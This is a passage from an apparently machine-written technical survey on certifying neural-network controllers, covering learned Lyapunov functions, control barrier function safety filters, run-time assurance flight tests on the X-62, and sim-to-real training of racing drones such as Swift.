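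A computer-generated proof depends on the correctness of the program that checks it. Yang and colleagues found that the code behind an earlier result for a six-state aircraft had skipped parts of the region, and that the corrected code failed to verify the result. They also mention errors and reproducibility problems in Chang and colleagues' results beyond two dimensions.

### Larger regions and faster proofs

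Training on counterexamples mainly repairs a policy and a V that already almost work. *PolarNet* (2026) describes another family of methods, which repeatedly estimate the region of attraction during training and sample states from inside and just around it.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, combine the two ideas. Their first stage uses a theorem by Zubov about a special Lyapunov function W that stays below 1 inside the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge. For the plant dx/dt = −x + x³, one such function is

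W(x) = x²/(2 − x²)

W reaches 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, the edge of the region where trajectories return to zero. An ordinary Lyapunov function such as x² does not mark this edge. The learner can therefore use its current W to choose states on both sides of the edge, and it enlarges the training box whenever convergent trajectories leave the box. Random sampling wouldn't work well, because the region found for a cart balancing a pole filled less than 1% of the final box. The second stage removes the remaining counterexamples.

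The resulting regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Volume exaggerates the difference in high dimensions. With six state variables, a region with 150,000 times the volume extends about seven times as far in each direction.

Li and colleagues also adapted their verifier to continuous time, and it was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems they could verify. But if each additional state multiplies the number of boxes by 64, even a verifier 10,000 times faster can handle only about two more states in the same time.

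Tighter bounds help more because they reduce the number of boxes. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use networks with a fixed limit on how steeply the output can change, and derive bounds on the second and third derivatives from this limit. Bounding each term separately gives an error proportional to the width h of the box, linear bounds give an error proportional to h², and bounds based on third derivatives can give one proportional to h³. If all the constants are 1 and the proof allows an error of 0.001, a region of width 1 with six states needs about 10¹⁸ boxes with the first method, 10⁹ with the second and 10⁶ with the third. Limiting the steepness makes the networks less flexible, but Wei and colleagues accept this in return for faster proofs. They tested the method on six simulated systems, from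 a pendulum to an industrial robot arm.

High dimension remains the most serious limitation. Yang and colleagues call their own systems moderate in size and name images, which have thousands of pixels, as a future goal. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also leaves high-dimensional systems to future work. Faster verifiers have made six or eight dimensions practical, but these results give no evidence that the same method could handle a walking robot controlled from camera images.

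Conservatism, in contrast, is mostly a practical inconvenience. If the certified region is smaller than the true one, the guarantee is still correct, but the engineer has to start the system closer to the target than necessary. For the iron ball, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* found that V also decreases at states outside the certified region and concluded that the true region of attraction is larger. That is plausible but not proven, because a trajectory starting at one of those states may leave the set where V decreases.

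### Which plant the proof covers

Yang and colleagues assume that the model is exact and that only the starting state is uncertain. Doyle's LQG loop would pass a test under these assumptions, because every stable linear loop has a quadratic Lyapunov function, yet an actuator 6% stronger than modeled made it unstable. In a simpler example, if a quadrotor is heavier than its model, the policy's thrust at the target only supports the modeled weight, so the quadrotor sinks and the target is no longer an equilibrium.

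The plant in the proof can itself be a neural network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which a small ReLU network, trained to approximate a planar quadrotor, replaces the equations of motion. This makes verification easier because every nonlinearity is a ReLU. A successful proof shows that the policy stabilises the network model of the quadrotor. Extending the result to the quadrotor itself requires a bound on the approximation error.

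A verifier can treat these errors as disturbances. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, a disturbance may raise V by up to ν at each step, so the verifier checks that the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)·V(x) + ν. From a state with V ≤ ρ, the next value is at most ρ − κρ + ν, so the state stays in the region V ≤ ρ whenever ν ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the loop tolerates disturbances that raise V by up to 0.1 per step. However, the verifier must search over disturbances as well as states, so each component of the disturbance adds a dimension to the search.

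Wei and colleagues avoid the extra dimensions by calculating the worst disturbance directly. For dx/dt = −x + d with |d| ≤ 0.2 and V = x², the worst d pushes away from the target, and dV/dt is at most −2x² + 0.4·|x|. This is negative for |x| above 0.2, so every trajectory gets arbitrarily close to the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. The condition involves only x, but it requires a known limit on the disturbance. That limit may vary with the state.

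Uncertain parameters such as mass can also become inputs. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains the policy and V on combinations of states and parameters, so the search for counterexamples covers a whole set of plants. Its first stage stops when fewer than 1% of the searches find a violation and the number of stored counterexamples has stopped growing. The resulting V is a good candidate but still needs a proof.

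### Learning the error bound from data

All these methods must be given the size of the model error. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Felix Berkenkamp and his co-authors estimated it with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the next state with a band of uncertainty that is narrow near recorded data and wide elsewhere. They required V to decrease for every next state inside the band. The set of states where this holds grows as the learner collects data.

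The scalar plant with a cubic term shows how safe exploration can enlarge the certified region. Its closed loop maps x to 0.41·x + 0.1·x³, which converges from any |x| below about 2.43, but the learner isn't given this formula. Suppose its prediction is correct, with an uncertainty of 0.05 for |x| up to 1, where it has data, and 0.5 more for every unit beyond. With V = |x|, the worst-case next state is closer to zero than x for |x| between 0.09 and 1.83, so the certified region extends to 1.83. The learner can safely try any action whose worst-case outcome stays within that region, which gives it data out to 1.83. If the uncertainty there also falls to 0.05, the region grows to 2.20, and after another round to 2.33. It can't grow past 2.39 unless the uncertainty falls further.

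The only probabilistic step in this proof is the claim that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true plant function lies inside the band at all states and in all rounds of learning. If it does, the rest is an ordinary Lyapunov argument with the band as the uncertainty set. A band that contained the function with probability 1 − δ at each state separately wouldn't be enough, because a trajectory passes through many states and the learner keeps changing the region.

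The confidence interval for the scalar plant in the first section served the same purpose, but it required the plant to be linear. A Gaussian process instead depends on its *kernel*, which measures the similarity between states, and, as Schoellig and colleagues note, on noise that is independent from sample to sample. If the real plant changes more abruptly than the kernel allows, for instance when a robot's foot touches the ground, the band can be too narrow, which makes the stated probability wrong.

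Berkenkamp and his co-authors check the decrease condition on a grid of states and add a margin to cover the states between grid points. With 100 points per axis, the grid has 10,000 points for two state variables and 10¹² for six, so this method also scales poorly with dimension. They trained a neural-network policy for a simulated pendulum, which never fell over during learning.

### Policies that are stable by construction

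Proofs after training can fail, and then the engineer has to train again. *React to Surprises*, whose policy class appeared earlier in connection with Doyle's plant, avoids this by restricting the search to stabilising policies. It sets three requirements for such a class:

- every policy in it must stabilise the closed loop, whatever the data, the reward and the training algorithm;
- the class should exclude as few good policies as possible;
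- the policy must vary smoothly with a list of unrestricted numbers, so that ordinary gradient methods can train it.

The construction starts with a *base controller* that already stabilises the plant and an *observer* that predicts the next measurement. The learned part receives the difference between the actual and predicted measurements and adds a correction to the base controller's action. The idea comes from work on linear systems by Youla and others in the 1970s.

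In the scalar example x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), suppose the base controller applies −0.79·x. With an exact model and a measured state, the surprise equals the disturbance w. The learned part can't influence w, so it doesn't create a second feedback path. If its output stays bounded for bounded surprises, the state also stays bounded whenever w is bounded. A network that received x directly could cancel the base controller and destabilise the loop.

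The learned part is a *recurrent equilibrium network* (REN), a network with memory, so the whole policy is called a Youla-REN. Formulas compute the network's weights from the trainable numbers in a way that makes the network stable for any choice of those numbers. A one-state version of this method updates the memory m by m(t+1) = tanh(θ)·m(t) + surprise. Whatever value gradient descent gives θ, tanh(θ) lies between −1 and 1, so the memory fades.

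When the model is wrong, the surprise also contains part of the state. If the true coefficient is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the surprise is w + 0.1·x, which depends on earlier corrections. If the learned part multiplies the latest surprise by a positive q, the loop then stays stable only for q up to 4.9. If the model error is bounded, the engineer can restore the guarantee by limiting how strongly the REN reacts.

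For nonlinear plants, *React to Surprises* aims for incremental stability, because the policy may have to work far from any single target. The construction provides this stability when the policy measures the full state, or when the plant is linear and the measurements are partial. Incremental stability can fail when a nonlinear plant has partial measurements and unknown disturbances. A weaker property then holds, in which trajectories converge in response to known inputs and unknown disturbances have a bounded effect. The second requirement, that the class contain every policy with the desired stability, is also only partly met, because the proof covers only certain kinds of nonlinear plants.

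The experiments in *React to Surprises* covered three situations in which ordinary reinforcement learning can easily produce an unstable policy. In the first, the reward is economic and doesn't penalise drifting away from a target. In the second, the training runs are short, so a slow instability may hardly affect the reward. Deviations that grow by 1% a step, for example, increase by only 64% in 50 steps but about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. In the third, the plant is uncertain. The paper reports that Youla-REN policies performed well in simulation and kept the loop stable under disturbances and model uncertainty.

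This approach needs no search over boxes, so a large network doesn't make the proof harder. It does need a base controller and an observer that have suitable stability proofs of their own. LQR and a Kalman filter meet this requirement for a linear plant with a good model, but for a nonlinear plant with many states, finding a suitable controller and observer can be as hard as finding a Lyapunov function.

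## Safety filters around unverified learned controllers

The proofs in the previous section cover a whole policy, and the computation they require grows quickly with the number of states. A *safety filter* is a small program that checks each action the learned policy proposes against a model and a set of limits, then passes it on or changes it as little as possible. Engineers verify only the filter, so the policy can be a neural network of any size, and retraining it doesn't invalidate the proof.

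Safety filters appeal to aircraft engineers because verifying a learned controller itself looks impractical. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Aviation software standards also call for evidence that a program does nothing beyond its requirements. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, points out that nobody can provide this evidence for a neural network by tracing its code to requirements.

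### Safety without convergence

A filter usually comes with a proof that the state stays within limits, but not that it reaches a target. A set of states is *forward invariant* if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. For example, the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) might have a target at 3 and a forbidden zone between 1 and 2. If the state starts at 0 and can move only in small steps, a filter can keep it out of the forbidden zone by holding it just below 1 forever, but then it never reaches the target.

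In two dimensions, a filter that makes the smallest possible change to each action won't necessarily guide the system around an obstacle, even when a route exists. In simulations for *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), many filtered trajectories stopped at the edges of obstacles. After the researchers tuned the controller and filter together under Lyapunov conditions, trajectories from the same starting points avoided the obstacles and converged to the target.

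A safety filter must check that the system can stay within its limits, as well as that it is within them now. A car that is 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second hasn't hit the wall yet, but if its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 4 metres per second every second, it needs 10²/(2·4) = 12.5 metres to stop. The filter must therefore keep the car in a smaller set of states, where the distance d and the speed v satisfy d ≥ v²/8. Such a set is *control invariant*, meaning that from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the state in the set.

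### The barrier condition

Let b be a function of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows an action only if

b(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − η)·b(x(t))

where the designer chooses η between 0 and 1. Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, use this form, and Schoellig and colleagues give a slightly more general one. Applying the inequality t times gives

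b(x(t)) ≥ (1 − η)ᵗ·b(x(0))

If b starts at zero or above, it stays there, so the safe set is forward invariant. A Lyapunov function may never increase, whereas b may decrease, but by no more than a fraction η of its current value per step.

For the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) with the limit x ≤ 1, a suitable function is b(x) = 1 − x. At x = 0.8, b is 0.2. With η = 1/2, b must be at least 0.1 after the next step, so

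0.2 − u ≥ 0.1, which means u ≤ 0.1

If the policy proposes 0.3, which would take the state to 1.1, the filter applies 0.1 instead and the state moves to 0.9. If the policy keeps proposing 0.3, the next actions are 0.05 and 0.025, and the state approaches 1 without reaching it. A proposal of −0.3 passes unchanged.

The filter also cuts a proposed action of 0.15, although that action would take the state only to 0.95. With η = 1, the filter would allow any action up to 0.2, so it would intervene less often but more abruptly.

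The function b is a *control barrier function* only if every safe state has at least one permitted action that satisfies the inequality. Here u = 0 always satisfies it. The car's distance from the wall is not a control barrier function, because a car 10 metres from the wall and approaching at 10 metres per second will hit it even under full braking.

### Reachability, barrier functions and predictive filters

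Schoellig and colleagues compare three ways to build a filter. *Reachability analysis* works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the actuators can't avoid them. A barrier filter uses a function b found by other means. A *predictive safety filter* plans ahead like MPC, but it keeps the first action as close as possible to the policy's proposal. Its plan must end in a small set already known to be safe.

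| Filter | Needed beforehand | Work at each step | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | A model, and a calculation over a grid of all states | Evaluates a stored function | Safety from approximately the largest possible safe set |
| Barrier function | A model and a valid b | Optimises one action | Safety from the set b ≥ 0, usually smaller than the largest |
| Predictive | A model and a small safe set to end in | Optimises a whole plan | Safety from every state that has a valid plan |

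All three proofs assume that the model is right, or that its errors stay within stated limits.

For the car, reachability analysis gives the set d ≥ v²/8. The method computes over a grid of states, so it is impractical for an aircraft model with eight states, where 100 points per axis would require 10¹⁶ points in total.

A barrier function can be much easier to find. If the car never exceeds 10 metres per second, then d ≥ 2.5·v also describes a control-invariant set, because full braking reduces 2.5·v by 10 metres every second and the car covers at most 10 metres in that time. But at top speed this rule requires 25 metres instead of 12.5. For complicated plants, finding any valid b can be hard, and if b is a trained network, it needs a proof, just as a learned Lyapunov function does.

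A predictive filter whose safe end state is standstill lets the car come as close to the wall as its brakes permit, provided the planning horizon is long enough. The car needs more than two seconds to stop from any speed above 8 metres per second, so a filter with a two-second horizon finds no valid plan at 10 metres per second, however far away the wall is.

Barrier filters usually need less computation. In continuous time, if the action enters the dynamics linearly, each decision is a small quadratic optimisation problem that is quick to solve. *ORN-CBF* (2025) tested a learned barrier function, trained on synthetic data, on a small ground robot. The filter ran 200 times per second on the robot's own computer. The MPC-based controllers used for comparison ran 20 times per second, planned one second ahead, and performed significantly worse than the barrier filters.

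### Training a policy with the filter switched on

Schoellig and colleagues also used a filter during training. They trained a *deep Q-network*, which learns to estimate the long-run reward of each available action, to swing up and balance a pole on a simulated cart. The network could push the cart left, push it right or do nothing. A barrier filter corrected any action that would have moved the cart outside the allowed positions, from −1 to 2.4. The agent with the filter stayed within these limits and reached high rewards after fewer interactions than the agent without one.

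This shows that a safety constraint doesn't have to slow learning. But the filtered learner has more information than the ordinary model-free learner it is compared with, because the filter contains knowledge of the cart's dynamics.

Adding a filter only after training can reduce performance, because the filter changes the plant that the policy acts on. *FAITH* (2026) trains a neural-network filter and a policy together. When the researchers left the filter's effect out of the policy's training, the reward fell because the policy didn't adapt to the filter's corrections. New policies trained with a finished, fixed filter in place reached measured safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in two test environments, though these rates don't prove that the policies are safe.

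### A barrier filter on a fighter jet

The largest hardware test of a barrier filter so far used the X-62, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test flight-control software. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe fourteen test scenarios over five flights in September 2024. They believe this was the first use of a barrier-function controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits the filter enforced.

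The filter relies on a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. At every moment, it uses a simplified model to predict what would happen if the aircraft began this turn immediately. Let h be the smallest safety margin along the predicted path, including a condition that the turn be completed. The aircraft then receives the command

(1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup command), with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

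where β is a positive constant. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has nearly full control. When h reaches zero, the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. The method needs neither a grid nor an optimisation, which makes it practical for a model with eight states.

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and descend below 18,700 feet, and the filter kept the aircraft within those limits. In another test, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it from crossing a virtual fence. A level turn at that angle subjects the pilot to 1/cos 75° ≈ 3.9 times normal gravity, just below the test limit of 4 g.

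The measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter capped only the commanded load, on the assumption that the actual load follows the command with a simple lag. The real aircraft's response is more complicated, and the load overshot. Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen scenarios as successes, which seems fair for the position limits but generous for the load limit. They suggest adding a margin or using a better actuator model.

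The filter also intervened quite far above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bounced gently while the pilot pushed against it. A stronger intervention would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control.

A hostile pilot is a reasonable substitute for a faulty neural network, because the proof holds for almost any commands the filter receives. But a network can change its commands much faster than a pilot can, and these flights didn't test such rapid changes.

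### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

The overshoot on the X-62 came from an error in the model. In the scalar example, suppose that a steady disturbance of 0.05 per step pushes the state upwards, the filter's model omits it, and the policy always pushes as hard as the filter allows. Then

b(x(t+1)) = (1 − η)·b(x(t)) − 0.05

and b settles at −0.05/η. With η = 1/2, the state ends up at 1.1, and with η = 1 at 1.05. The smaller η makes this violation worse because the filter corrects only half of it at each step.

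An actuator that is stronger than modelled by a factor m has the opposite effect. The inequality then allows b to become (1 − m·η)·b, which is nonnegative only if m is at most 1/η. With η = 1/2, the actuator can be up to twice as strong as modelled, while with η = 1 there is no margin. No single η is therefore best against both kinds of error.

A designer who knows a limit on the disturbance can include it in the condition. If the disturbance never exceeds 0.05, this lowers the largest permitted action at x = 0.8 from 0.1 to 0.05, and the state never passes 1.

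Errors in the measured state are just as harmful. If the sensor reads 0.1 too low, the filter lets the true state approach 1.1 while the recorded state stays within the limit of 1. If the sensor freezes at 0.8, the filter allows another 0.1 at every step, and the state is past the limit after three steps. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements for a filter, along with feasible corrections and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

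One common fallback is a *soft constraint*, which allows violations but penalises them. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a large enough linear penalty ensures that the solution violates a constraint only when the constraints cannot all be satisfied. With soft constraints, the filter always returns an action, but it no longer guarantees safety.

A filter can also work as designed and still miss a serious danger. The model used on the X-62 left out changes in airspeed, and none of the filter's limits covered the rapid loss of speed that occurred during some of the tests. An aircraft can stay within its altitude floor, fence and load limits while losing the speed it needs to remain within them. Singletary and colleagues propose limits on the pitch angle and the angle of attack, but the filter would still protect only against hazards that its designers thought to include.

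### Policies that depend on the filter

At x = 0.8, any proposal of 0.1 or more produces the same action, 0.1. If the reward depends only on the plant's behavior, proposals of 0.1 and 0.3 earn the same reward, so the reward can't teach the policy to prefer one over the other. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) calls the resulting evaluation problem *filter masking*. A test report can show high rewards and no violations for a policy that hasn't learned anything about safety. The paper recommends counting violations before and after filtering, and also testing with the final safety guard switched off.

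This dependence may be acceptable if the policy will never run without its filter, and the *FAITH* results show that training through the filter improves performance. But the policy then no longer provides a second layer of protection. Suppose the filter fails in one step out of 10,000, independently of the policy. If the policy proposes a dangerous action in 1% of steps, one gets through about once in a million steps, compared with once in 10,000 if the policy relies on the filter at every step.

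Wu and Drgoňa object more broadly that a filter that corrects one action at a time can produce a poor trajectory, so they build the barrier condition into the training loss and use no filter afterwards. They prove that a finite number of training samples can be enough to guarantee that the policy respects its limits. The proof needs bounds on how sharply the plant, the constraint and the policy can vary, and it assumes that a sequence of actions satisfying the barrier condition exists from every safe starting state. In simulations, violations fell to zero as the number of samples grew. The method avoids the computation a filter needs during operation, but it relies on the model as a filter does and removes the filter's independent check.

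### Error bounds with a stated probability

The Gaussian processes in the previous section can provide a disturbance limit from data if their assumptions about the plant hold. *Conformal prediction* can also provide one, without assuming that the errors follow a particular probability distribution. It requires only that the past errors and the next one be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

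Suppose an engineer has recorded 99 prediction errors. If the next error is exchangeable with them, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error with probability at most 5%. The engineer can use that value as the filter's disturbance limit.

A 5% risk per step is far too high for most machines. If the errors were independent, the chance of exceeding the limit at least once in 100 steps would be 99.4%. A better method is to record 99 complete runs and take the largest error from each. With a probability of at least 99%, the largest of these 99 values is at least as large as every error in the next run, so a filter that uses it as its limit keeps that whole run safe with the same probability. The engineer would need 999,999 runs to reach a failure probability of one in a million this way.

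Feedback can also break the exchangeability assumption by causing the distribution shift described in the first section. A new error limit changes the filter's corrections and therefore the states the plant visits, so the recorded runs may no longer represent the next run.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the method to warn test pilots instead of correcting their commands. The monitor estimates the risk in the next few moments, early enough for the pilot to abort a manoeuvre. The researchers calibrate it on simulated flights, so the stated error rate applies to a real flight only to the extent that the simulation is realistic.

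### Run-time assurance in flight tests

Aerospace engineers use the term *run-time assurance* for any system that monitors a controller during operation and intervenes when necessary. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three types. A *filtering* system makes small changes to commands, a *switching* system carries out a planned safety manoeuvre and then hands control back, and a *latched* system keeps control until specified conditions are met.

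Researchers analysed a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would steer an aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A barrier filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a virtual fence. The test aircraft also has *safety trips* that switch the experimental controller off if it leaves a restricted part of the flight envelope. A human safety pilot is the last defence. For each command in the system, the researchers asked what would happen if it came at the wrong time, lasted too long or didn't come at all. A proof about the barrier function doesn't cover such mistakes in the connections between components.

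Learned controllers have since flown on the X-62 in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights, including mock dogfights in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of a piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board could disengage the software but never had to during the dogfights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the original simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and the team added them before the live flights.

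These accounts credit the preparation and the safety pilots, and they don't mention a barrier filter. In Singletary and colleagues' flights on the same aircraft, the filter supervised a human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a barrier filter with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulation of the X-62. The X-62 work therefore provides flight evidence for the filter and the learned controller separately, but only simulation evidence for the two together. Logan (2025), writing for Shield AI, a company that took part in the DARPA programme, describes an internal project to add several run-time monitors to its autonomy software in accordance with an industry standard.

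In Cofer's example, a neural network helps an aircraft taxi by using camera images to estimate its distance from the centreline. Separate monitors estimate the same distance from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. If the monitors predict too large a deviation, the system slows or stops the aircraft. To test this setup, the engineers deliberately used a badly trained network, trained only on morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

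The same presentation raises the question of whether engineers can always define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because GPS provides an independent position and stopping is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so for collision avoidance there, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a conventional backup planner alongside the neural one. A selector predicts the path each plan would produce and the path of the other aircraft, then chooses a plan.

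### When nobody can write down the state

A robot that works from camera images may face hazards that are hard to express as positions and speeds. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) applies the barrier condition to a *latent state*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the robot's observations. The filter's arithmetic stays the same, but the safe set is now a region of latent states. If the network gives a dangerous scene and a harmless one nearly the same latent state, no filter on that state can distinguish the two scenes.

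The researchers tested the filter on a policy they had trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Without a filter, the policy's safety rate in simulation was 41%. They compared the barrier filter with one that overrides the policy's actions only at the safety boundary. The barrier filter's corrections were on average 45% smaller than the other filter's when the researchers trained the learned safety score to vary smoothly, but only 13% smaller otherwise. A barrier condition limits how fast the score may fall, so a score that jumps between neighbouring states makes the filter's corrections jump too. On a real robot arm, the barrier filter kept the arm safe and left the policy in control for more of the motion than the other filter did.

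## Racing drones trained in simulation and judged by results

Safety filters and Lyapunov proofs both need a model of the plant, and a racing drone is hard to model. When it flies at 100 km/h, the airflow around its four propellers is complicated, and hard manoeuvres lower the battery voltage, which reduces thrust. Engineers who build the fastest autonomous drones therefore train a policy in simulation, fly it, and measure how often and how fast it finishes.

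There is a good case for judging a racing policy by its results. A test flight runs the policy on the real drone, in the states that the policy itself reaches, so the result doesn't depend on a model and includes the distribution shift that feedback causes. A crash on a closed track usually destroys only the drone. The competing controllers often lack proofs too. Racing is a nonconvex problem, and *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) points out that this causes difficulties for the stability theory of MPC as well as for its solvers.

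### Swift

In June 2022, an autonomous drone called Swift raced three human champions in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. Each lap was 75 metres long and led through seven square gates, and the first drone to finish three laps won. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion. Swift used only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer.

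One neural network detected the gates in the camera image, and a Kalman filter combined the detections with the motion data to estimate the drone's state. The policy was a second, small network with two layers of 128 units. It took the estimated state, the position of the next gate and its own previous action as inputs, and output a total thrust and three rotation rates, the same commands that a human pilot gives. A conventional low-level controller turned these into motor commands.

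Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward function rewarded progress towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view, and penalised abrupt commands and crashes. Training took 100 million simulated steps, which ran in 50 minutes on a workstation.

A policy usually performs worse on the real plant than in its simulator, a loss called the *sim-to-real gap*. To reduce it, the team flew the first policy for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. From these recordings they built two corrections to the simulator. One predicted the acceleration missing from the simulator in a given state by averaging over the five most similar recorded moments. The other, a Gaussian process, generated random but realistic errors in the state estimate. They then trained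 the policy for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. Repeating the procedure changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

In simulated tests with simple aerodynamics and exact state estimates, an MPC that tracked a precomputed time-optimal trajectory had the fastest lap. With realistic aerodynamics or noisy estimates, only Swift, which was trained with these corrections, could complete a lap. The MPC failed, as did an uncorrected policy and one trained with randomised dynamics and observations. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison wasn't entirely fair, because only Swift had real flight data. When they gave all the methods the model of the estimation errors, the others got further round the track, but only Swift completed it reliably.

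Swift won 15 of its 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also had the fastest race time, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate and two from being slower. If the races are treated as independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 39% to 79%. The results show that Swift could race at the level of these champions, but 25 races are too few to show that it was better.

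Swift had some advantages besides its policy. Its reaction time was 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it measured its own accelerations, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. But its camera delivered only 30 images per second, while the pilots' cameras delivered 120. The pilots could also slow down when they had a clear lead. Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, even when finishing safely would have been enough to win.

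### What domain randomisation optimises

Swift's training did not randomise the simulated drone's dynamics, but most other racing policies rely on domain randomisation. The experiment on Doyle's plant varied only the actuator's gain, whereas engineers may vary dozens of parameters for a drone, such as the coefficients of drag and thrust.

Let J(π, θ) be the cost of policy π on a drone with parameters θ, and let d be the distribution from which the engineer draws θ. Training searches for the policy that minimises

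E[J(π, θ)], with θ drawn from d

A worst-case design instead minimises the largest value of J(π, θ) over a set of parameters. This can produce a different policy from optimising the average. Suppose a faster line through a corner earns 1 extra point of reward on every simulated drone that survives it, while a crash loses 10 points. Training on the average then favours the faster line as long as it crashes fewer than one in eleven of the drones. But a real drone has one set of parameters, and if the faster line crashes simulated drones with similar parameters, the real one may crash every time. In the LQR problem, the infinite cost of instability rules such policies out, but a finite crash penalty doesn't. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) warns that optimising the average can be unacceptable where safety or regulation demands good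 performance in rare conditions.

The loss in performance depends on the chosen distribution, often in a strongly nonlinear way. One example is the scalar plant from the first section, with a drawn uniformly between 1.2 − b and 1.2 + b. For b = 0.4, the fixed gain with the lowest average LQR cost is about 2% worse than the optimum when a is exactly 1.2. For b = 0.8 it is 17% worse, and for b ≥ 1 no fixed gain has a finite average cost.

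Engineers have to find out by experiment how much accuracy, if any, a drone controller loses when it is designed to handle more variation. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) optimised simulated quadrotor controllers with different amounts of variation in mass, inertia and thrust, then tested all of them with 20% variation. Increasing the variation in training from 20% to 40% slightly reduced a learned policy's position error, from 11.9 to 11.3 centimetres, but raised a conventional controller's error from 16.1 to 21.6 centimetres.

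Existing theory gives little help in choosing the distribution. Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that a policy can transfer without any real data under certain conditions, and stress that memory helps it adapt to the system it is controlling. But according to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the known bound for uniform randomisation grows like N³·log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators. That paper instead fits the distribution to recordings from the real system. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) adds that with many parameters, uniform sampling almost never produces a drone close to the real one. With 30 parameters, the chance that a sampled drone has every parameter in the same half of its range as the real drone is about one in a billion,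 so the policy has to tolerate differences between the real drone and every drone it trained on.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) claims that all known bounds on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomisation assume, at a minimum, a finite set of actions. This seems to overlook the LQR results of Fujinami and colleagues, which allow continuous actions but cover only linear plants.

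### Optimal control against reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues asked why learned policies were winning. They compared a PPO policy with two controllers that represented the state of the art in optimal control. *Trajectory tracking* computes the fastest possible flight beforehand, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to follow it. *Contouring control* follows a path but chooses its own speed, trading progress along the path against deviation from it. The learned policy has neither a trajectory nor a path. At step k, it earns

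|g − p(k−1)| − |g − p(k)| − 0.01·|ω|

where g is the centre of the next gate, p the drone's position and ω its rotation rate. The first two terms add up to the distance gained on the gate. A crash costs 10.

All three methods were designed using the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them from 50 random starting positions in two simulators, both with a 40-millisecond delay. One simulator used the simple model with random changes in thrust and drag, and the other used realistic aerodynamics. They also tested the methods on a real drone.

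| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

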